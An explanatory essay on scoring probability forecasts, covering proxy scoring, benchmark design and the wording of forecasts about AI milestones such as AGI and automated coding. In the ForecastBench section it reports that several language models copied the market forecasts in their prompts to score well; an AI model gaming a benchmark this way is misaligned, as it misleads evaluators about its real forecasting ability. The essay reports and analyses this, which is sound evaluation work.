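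Winning a comparative test doesn't show that a forecaster's numbers are correct. If the chance were 20% on every question, the likelihood test would favour Ana in the long run, although she and Ben would both be ten points off. Foster and Vohra report another result by Olszewski and Sandroni, that if none of the forecasters knows the truth, each can independently produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test. Feinberg and Stewart's stricter version stops two false experts from both passing, except on a topologically small set of sequences. However, it can fail a true expert, and it doesn't work if the false experts coordinate their random choices.

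### Predictors that nobody can tell apart

Computer scientists face the same problem with programs that assign a probability to each person in a database. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) gives the example of the probability that Alice will die within the next 12 months. Nobody can measure this probability directly, because that would require repeating Alice's year many times and averaging the results.

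One response is a standard called outcome indistinguishability, which compares two tables listing the same people and their recorded features. One table has their actual outcomes, and the other has outcomes drawn at random using a program's predicted probabilities. The program meets the standard, for a given set of statistical checks, if nobody using those checks could tell which table has the actual outcomes. Stricter versions also let the checks use the program's predictions.

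A program can meet this standard even if its probabilities don't match the chances. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 research projects succeed and that nothing on record distinguishes them from the rest. Each project may have had a 25% chance, or 250 may have been bound to succeed and the rest bound to fail, for reasons nobody recorded. A program that assigns 25% to every project could pass every check in either case, so the data can't show whether the 25% was a chance or only a measure of ignorance.

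Data can still help when two programs' forecasts differ in many cases. Suppose that on one large group, program A's forecasts average 40%, program B's average 20%, and 25% of the events happen. A's forecasts were 15 points too high on average and B's were five points too low. Lowering all of A's forecasts for that group by 15 points reduces its average squared error there by 0.15², or 0.0225. The analyst can then look for another large group on which the forecasts differ. Each correction reduces an error that can't fall below zero, so eventually there will be no large group left on which the forecasts differ by a large amount.

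At the end, the two programs nearly agree about most cases, and both have better records than before. But they may still agree on the wrong number for Alice. Outcomes provide even less of a check on one-off forecasts. If Ana had made 1,000 forecasts and changed only the one about M from 30% to 60%, her average Brier score would change by less than 0.001.

### The record of long-range forecasts

A track record may not even show whether people can forecast far ahead. In a 2019 review for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Luke Muehlhauser looked at past forecasts looking ten or more years ahead and found it hard to learn much from them.

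Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was for "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Others were precise but hard to check. One from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the researchers who checked it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over.

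Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Having half of one's predictions come true is a good result for someone who was 50% confident in them, but a bad one for someone who was 90% confident. And most of the exercises had no baseline, such as a simple extrapolation of past trends, so nobody could tell whether the forecasters were skilled or had picked easy questions, such as whether the world will have more than five billion people in ten years.

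Muehlhauser also doubted that the forecasters had much incentive to be accurate, since many exercises had no plan for checking the results. Few studies allowed confident conclusions about what made some forecasts better than others, and it was unclear how far any lessons would apply to Open Philanthropy's own forecasts. A follow-up study that Open Philanthropy commissioned treated every forecast as a claim about roughly when something would first happen, which led to odd verdicts in many cases.

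The best evidence came from the political scientist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts precise questions about events up to 25 years away. In a 2006 blog post that Foster and Vohra quote, he says that optimists making ten-year forecasts gave 65% probabilities to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time, while pessimists gave 70% to bleak scenarios that came true 12% of the time. These gaps suggest serious overconfidence, but they may be based on few cases. Muehlhauser reports that only a few of the ten-year forecasts, and none of the 25-year ones, had come due in time for Tetlock's 2005 book. In the book, accuracy fell towards chance over about five years, though by less than Muehlhauser had expected.

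Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project mostly asked about events one to six months away. About a year before questions closed, ordinary participants were roughly no better than chance at telling which outcome was more likely, while "superforecasters", the project's best performers, did substantially better. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with superforecasters losing accuracy only slowly over longer periods, but the project didn't test that. Most of the forecasts from Tetlock's earlier study were due to resolve by 2022, and he and his colleagues published further evidence from the long-range ones in 2023. Muehlhauser's ideal study would test several forecasting methods on many precise long-range questions, but the results would take at least ten years.

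## Can a forecast be scored before the event is settled?

A grader who wants to compare Ana and Ben in mid-2027 may have to wait until the end of 2029 for the outcome of test M, and the grade may then be too late to help anyone decide whose forecasts to rely on. Waiting also makes it hard to pay forecasters. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (2017) gives the example of a question on whether humanity will have travelled to Mars by 2030. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues doubt that forecasters would wait that long for their money, or trust that the system would still exist to pay them.

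In proxy scoring, a grader scores a forecast before the event is settled by using an estimate in place of the unknown outcome. Other methods use only the forecasts, or the part of the waiting time that has already passed.

### Replacing the outcome with an estimate

Write *q* for the estimate, or proxy, which could be the average forecast of a large crowd. A forecaster's proxy score is

(*f* − *q*)²

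If a crowd puts the probability of a pass at 27% on the forecast date, Ana's proxy score is 0.0009 and Ben's is 0.0289, so Ana is ahead the same day.

This ranks forecasters fairly if the proxy is right on average. Let *p* be the chance of the event. The proxy depends partly on luck, because a different crowd would have given a slightly different number. If *q* averages *p*, whatever *p* is, then the expected proxy score is

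(*f* − *p*)² + Var(*q*)

where Var(*q*) is the proxy's average squared distance from *p*. That term is the same for everyone who answers the question, so whoever is closer to the chance has the better expected score. Witkowski and colleagues call such a proxy unbiased, and they prove that squared proxy scoring is strictly proper exactly when the proxy is unbiased. The proxy doesn't have to equal the chance on any particular question.

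The outcome is itself an unbiased proxy, since it is 1 with chance *p* and 0 otherwise, so outcome scoring is a special case of proxy scoring. It is also the noisiest case, because no other unbiased proxy between 0 and 1 has a larger variance.

With a steadier proxy, a grader needs far fewer questions. Ana's lead over Ben on one question is

(0.1 − *q*)² − (0.3 − *q*)² = 0.4*q* − 0.08

Suppose they answer many independent questions, the chance is 30% on each, and an unbiased proxy for that chance has a standard deviation of ten percentage points. Ana's expected lead is 0.04 per question under either proxy or outcome scoring, but the standard deviation of her lead is 0.04 under proxy scoring and 0.183 under outcome scoring. Her expected lead therefore reaches two standard errors after four questions under proxy scoring, compared with 84 under outcome scoring.

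A biased proxy can favor the wrong forecaster. If it averages 15% when the chance is 30%, Ben's expected lead is 0.02 per question, and asking more questions makes the grader more confident in the wrong forecaster. For this pair, the ranking is still correct as long as the proxy's average stays above 20%, halfway between their forecasts, but only an unbiased proxy ranks every possible pair correctly.

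### Trials with real forecasters

Witkowski and colleagues tested proxy scoring on data from the third year of the Good Judgment Project, Tetlock's geopolitical forecasting tournament. They averaged each person's forecasts from the first seven days of a question, which left 5,728 forecasts by 426 people on 98 questions.

Their proxy was an adjusted crowd average. If the crowd's mean forecast is *m*, the proxy is

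*q* = *m*² / (*m*² + (1 − *m*)²)

This pushes the mean away from 50%, so that 70% becomes 84%. Their example of a biased coin shows why that can help. The coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with each bias equally likely, and two people each toss it once in private. Someone who sees heads should give the next toss a 68% probability of heads. But if both people say 68%, the coin has landed heads twice, and the probability of heads on the next toss is about 76%. The plain average is still 68% because each person's forecast uses only their own toss.

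The trial used 210 pairs of people who had at least 60 questions in common. For each pair, the researchers scored 30 questions against the outcomes to see who did better, then tried to predict that winner from scores on other questions. With 30 other questions, they predicted the winner correctly 71% of the time from outcome scores and 65% of the time from proxy scores.

The winner on 30 questions may just have been lucky. If each of two sets of questions identifies the truly better forecaster with probability *c*, they agree with probability *c*² + (1 − *c*)². An agreement rate of 71% therefore implies that *c* is about 82%. By similar reasoning, proxy scoring identified the better forecaster about 73% of the time. It did slightly better than outcome scoring with four questions or fewer but improved more slowly as questions were added, as one would expect from a proxy with little noise and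 some bias.

The adjustment can change who wins. If the crowd's mean forecast for M is 30%, Ana scores a perfect 0 against the mean and Ben scores 0.04. Against the adjusted proxy of 15.5%, Ana scores 0.021 and Ben scores 0.003, so Ben wins. Researchers had tuned the exponent of 2 on earlier seasons of the tournament, where they knew the outcomes. Few long-range AI questions have been resolved, so a grader would have little data for tuning the exponent and little basis for choosing between the two proxies.

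Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, asked 406 people about 12 events in US politics, the economy and the COVID-19 pandemic, mostly around the November 2020 election. They used an expected Brier score, which averages the Brier scores that a forecaster could get, weighted by the crowd's probabilities. In their example, Himmelstein gives himself a 15% probability of finishing his dissertation before the end of 2022, and the crowd says 25%. His two-sided Brier score will be 1.445 if he finishes in time and 0.045 if he doesn't, so his expected score is

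0.25 × 1.445 + 0.75 × 0.045 = 0.395

His expected Brier score is his squared distance from the crowd's forecast, 0.02, plus 0.375, which depends only on the crowd's forecast. The expected Brier score and the squared distance therefore rank people the same way if they answer the same questions.

Among the 175 people who took part in all five rounds, average expected Brier scores correlated at 0.66 with average actual ones. Himmelstein and colleagues also split 11 of the questions into groups of five and six in all 462 possible ways. Expected scores on one group predicted actual scores on the other almost as well as actual scores on the first group did. The forecaster with the best expected score so far was about as accurate as the average of a much larger random group. Most of the benefit came from excluding people who made large errors, and the method was less good at telling strong forecasters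 apart. The questions concerned events weeks or months away, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts for 2029.

Himmelstein later led the development of the Forecasting Proficiency Test, which combines cognitive tasks, such as extending patterns and revising probabilities, with some real forecasting questions. The test predicts more than 60% of the variation in forecasting performance elsewhere, and the cognitive tasks alone predict about 40%. The cognitive tasks don't depend on any future outcome, but the forecasting questions take a month or more to resolve. A high mark for Ana would be a reason to trust her 30% more than Ben's 10%, but neither forecast would have been scored.

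### Chance, or agreement with the crowd?

Proxy scoring seems to be a practical form of chance scoring when the proxy is an unbiased estimate of the chance. A crowd's forecast may not meet that condition, since it summarizes other people's credences and can be well calibrated without being unbiased.

In the earlier case, the chance is 10% on half the questions and 50% on the rest. A crowd that can't tell the two halves apart says 30% every time, so it is well calibrated but wrong about the chance on every question. A forecaster who knows the real chances gets a proxy score of 0.04 on every question, while someone who always says 30% gets a perfect 0. Scored against outcomes, the first forecaster's expected score is 0.17 and the second's is 0.21, so the proxy reverses the correct ranking.

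In the secret laboratory case, the chance of a pass is 95%. If the crowd says 30%, Ana gets a perfect proxy score, and an employee of the laboratory who says 95% gets 0.42. A larger crowd doesn't help, because averaging cancels only the errors that differ from person to person, and people who read the same news make many of the same errors.

Proxy scoring also gives Ana an incentive to predict the crowd. If she is 30% confident of a pass but expects the crowd to say 15%, she can expect the best score by reporting 15%. Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that when forecasters' own reports make up the proxy, there can be equilibria in which nobody is truthful. For example, if everyone expects everyone else to say 10%, each does best by saying 10%.

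A grader can reduce this problem by comparing Ana's December 2026 forecast with a crowd's forecast a year later. Suppose Ana expects that crowd to know everything she knows now and more, and to reason from it as she would. Her expected value for the crowd's forecast then equals her current credence, so she does best by reporting that credence. This argument doesn't depend on chances, so it works even if M has none.

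A benchmark could instead treat the crowd's forecast as the correct level of confidence, and penalize a language model for being more or less confident than the crowd. The benchmark would then treat the crowd's mistakes as correct, and the outcomes of events would not change that.

### How ForecastBench uses the crowd

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares language models with human forecasters. It takes some questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and generates others from datasets such as economic statistics. It scored forecasts on unresolved market questions by proxy, using the squared difference between each forecast and the platform's crowd forecast from the day before. Once a question resolved, the score used the outcome instead of the crowd forecast.

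Their reason was that crowd forecasts approach the truth as the resolution date gets closer. That is a good reason to trust the crowd on a question that closes next week, but a weaker one for distant questions. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, notes that its set of ForecastBench market questions includes some that resolve as late as 31 December 2050.

Copying the crowd is an obvious way to do well on such a score. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that several models were copying the market forecasts in their prompts. Forecasts from one of them, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's and matched the market's number exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

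The benchmark now seems to score market questions only after they resolve, and to use the crowd as a measure of difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula. If *m* is the market price and *x* the outcome, then apart from a constant the adjusted score is

(*f* − *x*)² − (*m* − *x*)²

The unavoidable part of the expected Brier score, *p*(1 − *p*), appears in both terms and cancels. This leaves (*f* − *p*)² − (*m* − *p*)², so in expectation the adjusted score measures how much closer the forecaster was to the chance than the market was, even though nobody knows the chance. The adjustment makes comparisons fairer when people answer different questions, although a good score still depends on how accurate the market was on those questions.

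*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which presents another benchmark for language models, also uses market prices as a rough measure of how predictable an event is at each moment. The same event can be very uncertain a week before it resolves and almost settled hours before.

Someone who submits the market price gets an adjusted score of zero, again apart from the constant. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's code and data, reports that 442 of the 527 entries with enough resolved market questions did significantly worse than the market price. After a correction for testing so many entries, none did significantly better. The analysis has not been peer reviewed, but it explains how to recompute its figures.

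Dominus also compares runs of ForecastBench's own models with and without the price in the prompt. The models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, on an index where 100 is perfect and always forecasting 50% scores 50. Submitting the ten-day-old price they were shown would have scored 70.9.

These figures matter for interpreting the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), which reports that a Cassi AI system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. The superforecasters had seen market prices too, so both scores partly reflect the crowd's knowledge. The comparison is also indirect, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out, because the superforecasters answered a fixed set of questions in 2024 and the AI systems have answered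 different ones since. Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August 2026, according to Dominus.

A grader can also avoid the wait by testing AI forecasters on past events. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) gives a system an archive of information and has it forecast, as of an earlier date, something that has since happened. One question, as of 1 July 2026, is whether the first estimate of UK second-quarter growth will exceed 0.6%. The official figure came out on 13 August. Karger and colleagues avoid questions with known answers because a model may have learned the answers in training, and published estimates of when its training data end can be wrong. Even without this problem, such a test scores the system's forecasts on other questions, not its forecast for M.

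### How a forecast should move

If Ana revises her forecast several times before the deadline, a grader can examine the revisions without a crowd or an outcome. A coherent forecaster's expected next credence equals her present one. Suppose that Ana is at 30% and thinks there is a 40% probability that next year's news will take her to 60%. The other possibilities must then take her to 10% on average, because

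0.4 × 0.60 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.30

If she expected to be higher than 30% on average, she should already be higher.

She can still expect her forecast to move in a particular direction. Suppose she thinks the first pass has a 10% probability of happening in each of the three years before the deadline, or 30% in all. There is a 90% probability that no system passes in the first year, in which case her probability for each remaining year becomes 0.1/0.9, and her total forecast falls to about 22%. If a system does pass that year, her forecast rises to 100%. Her forecast will probably fall, but the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is still 30%.

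The same reasoning limits the probability she can give to a large rise in her confidence. Let *s* be her probability that her credence in a pass will ever reach 60%. Her present credence must then be at least 0.6*s*. Since it is 0.3, *s* can't exceed one half. More generally, a coherent person can be at most 50% confident that their credence will ever double, and at most 10% confident that it will ever rise tenfold. Ben, whose credence is 10%, should give at most a 20% probability to its ever reaching 50%.

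The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin compare how much a person's credence moves with how much uncertainty the person loses. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the credence. Uncertainty at credence *b* is *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a coherent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. Over one step from *b*₀ to *b*₁, where *b*₁ averages *b*₀, both sides come to

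E[*b*₁²] − *b*₀²

Over several steps, the two sides add up in the same way.

Suppose that Ana's forecasts at six-month intervals are 30%, 50%, 25% and 45%. Her movement is

0.20² + 0.25² + 0.20² = 0.1425

Her uncertainty has risen from 0.21 to 0.2475. She has changed her mind a great deal without becoming surer, which could mean that she overreacts to news.

It could also be bad luck. The table shows the possible results for the version of Ana who assigns a 10% probability to a pass in each of three years and updates perfectly at the end of each year.

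| What happens | Ana's initial probability | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system passes in the first year | 10% | 0.490 | 0.21 |
| A system passes in the second year | 10% | 0.611 | 0.21 |
| A system passes in the third year | 10% | 0.781 | 0.21 |
| None passes | 70% | 0.031 | 0.21 |

The average movement, weighted by her probabilities, is 0.21, as it should be. But movement doesn't equal the reduction in uncertainty in any single row. A grader who saw only the last row might think she had been too slow to change her mind, and one who saw only one of the other rows might think she had overreacted. The test therefore needs many series, and they need to be fairly independent, since one surprising AI release would move forecasts on many milestones together.

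It also can't detect a forecaster who ignores new information. A monthly forecast that stays at 30% until M resolves has no movement and no reduction in uncertainty, so the two match perfectly, as they would if it stayed at 80%.

### Scoring the years that have passed

Some forecasts say when an event will happen. Suppose Eve thinks that a certain milestone has a 20% probability of arriving in any year if it hasn't arrived already, and Finn thinks the probability is 5%. After three years without it, a grader can already give each of them a logarithmic score for those years:

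Eve: 3 × ln 0.80 = −0.669

Finn: 3 × ln 0.95 = −0.154

Finn is slightly ahead. If the milestone arrives in the fourth year, Eve overtakes him, with a total of −2.279 to his −3.150. She would finish ahead if it arrived in any of the first nine years.

Statisticians call the arrival time censored because the grader knows only that it is longer than three years. The score is still proper because it is the sum of the scores on a series of yearly questions: whether the milestone arrives in the first year, whether it arrives in the second if it didn't arrive in the first, and so on. Each question has an answer when its year ends, and a forecaster does best on each one by reporting their actual credence. This holds only if the grader's stopping date is independent of the event. If a platform tended to close questions once an event looked unlikely, forecasters would do better by exaggerating the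 probabilities for later years.

Scoring only the events that have happened distorts forecasts much more. Suppose Ana assigns a 10% probability to a pass in each of three years and 70% to no pass, and the grader gives her a logarithmic score only if a system passes. The 70% can never raise her score, so she does best by reporting one third for each year and 0% for no pass. Averaging scores over the questions resolved so far can cause a milder version of this problem, because a question with a deadline can resolve early only as "yes".

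A grader can't give partial scores of this kind to a bare "30% by the end of 2029". One forecaster who says it might mean 10% for each year, and another might expect any pass to come in the final year. After two years without a pass, the first would score ln 0.8, or −0.223, and the second would score a perfect 0.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

A grader can also check whether forecasts made on the same day contradict each other. Someone who gives a 40% probability to a pass by 2029 can't coherently give 35% to a pass by 2031, because any pass by 2029 also counts as a pass by 2031.

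The original ForecastBench allowed many such checks. Half of its questions for language models combined two other questions from the same set. A model had to give a probability for each of the four combinations of answers, and it also forecast the two events separately.

Suppose a model gives a 30% probability that some system will pass test M, 20% that both M and another test, N, will be passed, and 20% that M will be passed but N won't. The last two probabilities should add up to the first, but they add up to 40%. If the model's probabilities were used as prices for tickets that pay one dollar, a trader could buy a ticket on M for 30 cents and sell tickets on the two combinations for 20 cents each. The payouts would cancel, so the trader would make 10 cents whatever happened.

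The contradiction also adds a fixed amount to the model's squared error. Moving the three forecasts to 33.3%, 16.7% and 16.7% makes them coherent and lowers their total squared error by 0.0033 whatever the outcomes are. A grader can therefore calculate this avoidable part of the model's eventual error on the forecast date.

A model can satisfy these checks even if its forecasts use no information about the events. For a set of unrelated questions, it could give each event a 50% probability and each pair of events a 25% probability of both happening, and the numbers would be coherent. Ana's 30% for a pass and 70% for no pass are also coherent, as are Ben's 10% and 90%.

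## How should forecasts of AI milestones be worded and judged?

Ana's forecast is easy to score because test M has a clear pass mark and a fixed deadline. Published forecasts about AI often leave out something a grader needs. A grader has to know the forecast date, the deadline, the probability, the criterion (what would count as the event) and any condition the forecaster assumed.

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that "by 2026 or 2027" AI systems would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes him in *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of a panel of AI experts. The quoted prediction has no probability, its deadline could be the end of either year, and it is unclear whether "almost all things" includes physical work such as plumbing. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic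 predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to restate Anthropic's prediction so that events could prove it true or false. The post gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but describes the lack of intermediate predictions as unfortunate. A forecast of what AI systems would do by mid-2026, for example, would have given graders something to check before the main deadline.

### Three forecasts taken apart

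In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

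The panellists didn't forecast when such a system would exist. They gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then said when they would expect this if it happened at all. The median expert answered 80% and 2050. Someone who repeats only the date will say that experts expect AGI by 2050, but a single forecaster who gave both answers would think AGI by 2050 only 40% likely:

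0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

The experts also gave a 25% probability by 2039 and 75% by 2065, on the same condition. For our single forecaster, these become 20% and 60%, so the 50% date falls between 2050 and 2065. Even the 40% isn't exactly the panel's forecast, because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.

Years might also pass before most panellists agreed that AGI had arrived. The institute plans to run the panel only through 2028, so a grader in 2050 would have to track down the panellists or find substitutes.

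The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Companies don't actually have to make that choice, so a grader would have to guess what a company would do.

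Readers also couldn't tell what the forecasters were assuming. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that they hadn't made clear whether they were forecasting when milestones would really arrive or when they would arrive if nobody slowed AI down. Their supplementary materials implied the former, but some of them had been assuming the latter. They decided to make later forecasts conditional on progress "as fast as is technically feasible", but this doesn't resolve the ambiguity in the April ones. If a government delays AI development and mid-2028 passes without an Automated Coder, nobody will know whether that counts against Kokotajlo's April median.

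Metaculus asks when "weakly general" AI will arrive. To count, a single system has to pass a conversation test, solve a set of language puzzles, do well on the maths section of a US university entrance exam and learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. On 26 July 2026 the median forecast was 23 August 2028, later than the median in August 2025.

A median forecast can move later even if forecasters don't think progress has slowed. If they thought the event equally likely in every month until it happened, their median would always be the same distance away, so eleven months without the event would make it eleven months later. The criterion may also contribute to the delay, since no company has much reason to train a system on an old video game to settle a forecasting question. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds a stricter Metaculus definition of AGI both too hard and too easy.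 The definition requires robotics, which lags behind other parts of AI, but a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs or help automate science.

| Forecasters | Forecast date | Event | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | This happens before 2100 | 50% by 2050 |
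| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | A company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI | Unclear | 50% by mid-2028 |
| Metaculus community | 26 July 2026 | One system meets four standards | None | 50% by 23 August 2028 |

All three forecasts have a median date within the next few decades, but they are for different events, and the date from the institute's experts leaves out the 20% probability that their event won't happen this century. The dates therefore don't show that the experts are 22 years more cautious than Metaculus users.

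### How the question changes the answer

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, some answered a question about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others answered one about machines that could do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance 23 years ahead for tasks and 92 years ahead for occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, which makes the 69-year gap hard to explain.

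The survey's organisers also varied the form of the question. They asked some people how probable a milestone was by certain years, and others by what year it would reach a certain probability. In surveys of this kind, the first form has tended to produce later dates. Suppose Ana gives a 30% chance of a pass by the end of 2029, but also answers "the end of 2029" when asked when a pass becomes 50% likely. If a system passes by then, her Brier score is 0.49 on the first answer and 0.25 on the second. A grader who has only one of these answers won't notice that she contradicts herself.

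A different problem arose when the institute reported its panel's forecasts of AI progress. Panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress and predicted what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each came closest to reality. On average they predicted 23% for the rapid scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected its wording after readers objected. The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. One expert might be sure that exactly 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. Another might think there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both expect a 23% share on average, but only the second gives rapid progress anything like a 23% probability.

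The percentage of forecasters who predict an event can also look like a probability. *Introducing LEAP* reports that 23% of experts predicted that AI would "saturate" FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2030. Suppose each of these experts thought it 60% likely and each of the others 40%. The average probability would then be about 45%, almost twice the reported figure. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, declared its hardest tier saturated in September 2026, more than four years before the deadline. But we can't calculate a Brier score from the 23%, because it isn't anyone's probability. Epoch had also published a corrected set of problems that June, so a careful question writer would need to specify which version counts.

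### Stating more than one date

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends summarising a survey with two points instead of a median. Its summary is that researchers think automating all tasks or occupations is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80%) by 2103. "Feasible" matters because a machine that could do a job might exist for years before anyone uses it.

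The philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should hold and state a broad probability distribution over dates. Well-informed people disagree widely about when AI will transform the world. To settle on a narrow range of years, you would have to give very little weight to the chance that some of them understand the question better than you do. Many of these people have broad distributions themselves.

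Kokotajlo is Ord's main example because he is known for expecting advanced AI soon. Ord discusses Kokotajlo's distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo thought there was only a 27% chance of such AI arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. If he summed this up as "four years", most people would hear "three to five years". Ord thinks people treat a named year as the moment when they may start complaining that nothing has happened.

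A proper scoring rule discourages forecasters from choosing broad distributions just to avoid being proved wrong, because unnecessary breadth lowers their expected score. Ord divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. A forecaster who holds those credences and reports them honestly expects a logarithmic score of −1.33. Reporting 90% for the next term, and splitting the other 10% equally among the other three periods, would give an expected score of −2.25. If the next term turned out to be right, however, the bolder report would score −0.11 and the honest one −1.05. Someone who knows more can therefore score better with a narrow forecast.

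Ord's own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, with an 80% range from three years to a century. One critic replied that people will disagree for years about whether such a point has come. Ord answered that precise criteria can specify the wrong thing. For example, a forecast of when AI could replace 99% of current remote jobs depends heavily on the last 1%, which may include jobs that people reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons. He has a point about planning, where the exact fate of those jobs hardly matters. Grading, though, requires something checkable, so forecasters could also forecast a precise milestone and say how closely they expect it to coincide with the less precise one.

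### What a miss shows

Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months in 2022 forecasting catastrophic risks and related questions. The superforecasters gave an AI system a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

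The result favours the experts over the superforecasters by 8.6 to 2.3, or nearly four to one. It also suggests that both groups paid too little attention to how AI could improve at mathematics. It doesn't settle whether either figure was too low as a claim about chance in 2022. ChatGPT came out late that year, and the investment that followed may have made a gold medal much more likely. Bad luck is also possible, since something with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 tries. Both groups underestimated progress on other AI benchmarks in the tournament too, which makes bad luck a less convincing explanation, but the same investment boom could have affected all of those results.

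The institute's 2026 panel forecast a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates the longest software task, measured by how long it would take a person, that a model can complete with 80% success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the predicted increase had occurred within 18 days.

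Later progress can't explain this, because Anthropic had announced the Mythos preview on 7 April and had been using it internally since February. The ability already existed when the panellists made their forecasts, but METR hadn't yet measured it. If METR was bound to test the model, the chance that the record would pass three hours that year was already close to 100%. Still, 3.4 hours was a median, so an expert who gave it should have seen a 50% chance that the final figure would be higher. A grader would need the rest of each expert's distribution to tell whether a much higher year-end figure should count as a serious miss.

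A harder case came in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the distributions from their August forecasting model all gave less than a 4% probability to AI speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to imply a factor of 1.7.

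If a rival model had given that result a 40% probability, the result would favour the rival by at least ten to one. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. If the true figure is at the low end, the event that the model gave under 4% didn't happen, even if AI caused all of the acceleration. The estimate also covers only one company. It gives good reason to distrust the August model, whose makers have begun looking for what went wrong, but it doesn't clearly settle whether the event happened.

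### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027* is a story and gives no probabilities for most of its predictions. In an AXRP interview, *50* (2026), Lifland explains that the authors wanted to make it as plausible as possible given how detailed it was. They accepted that details make a story less likely to come true. The overall timeline in *AI 2027* was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

A scenario in which each stage takes its most likely time can be much faster than its authors expect. Suppose a development has five stages, each with a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking 18. If every stage takes its most likely time, the development takes 30 months. The chance of that is only 8%, and the median is 54 months. If such a scenario doesn't happen on time, that alone doesn't show that its authors' probabilities were wrong.

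In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 story, and that most qualitative predictions were on track. The story predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, so the score rose by about a fifth of the predicted amount. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

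The 65% depends on how they combined the results. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%. On METR's measure of coding ability, progress was at 104% of the pace predicted by a central run of their 2025 forecasting model, but at 66% of the pace shown on their published graph, which contained an error. They may well have meant the central run, but readers saw the graph, and a grader has to choose which one to use.

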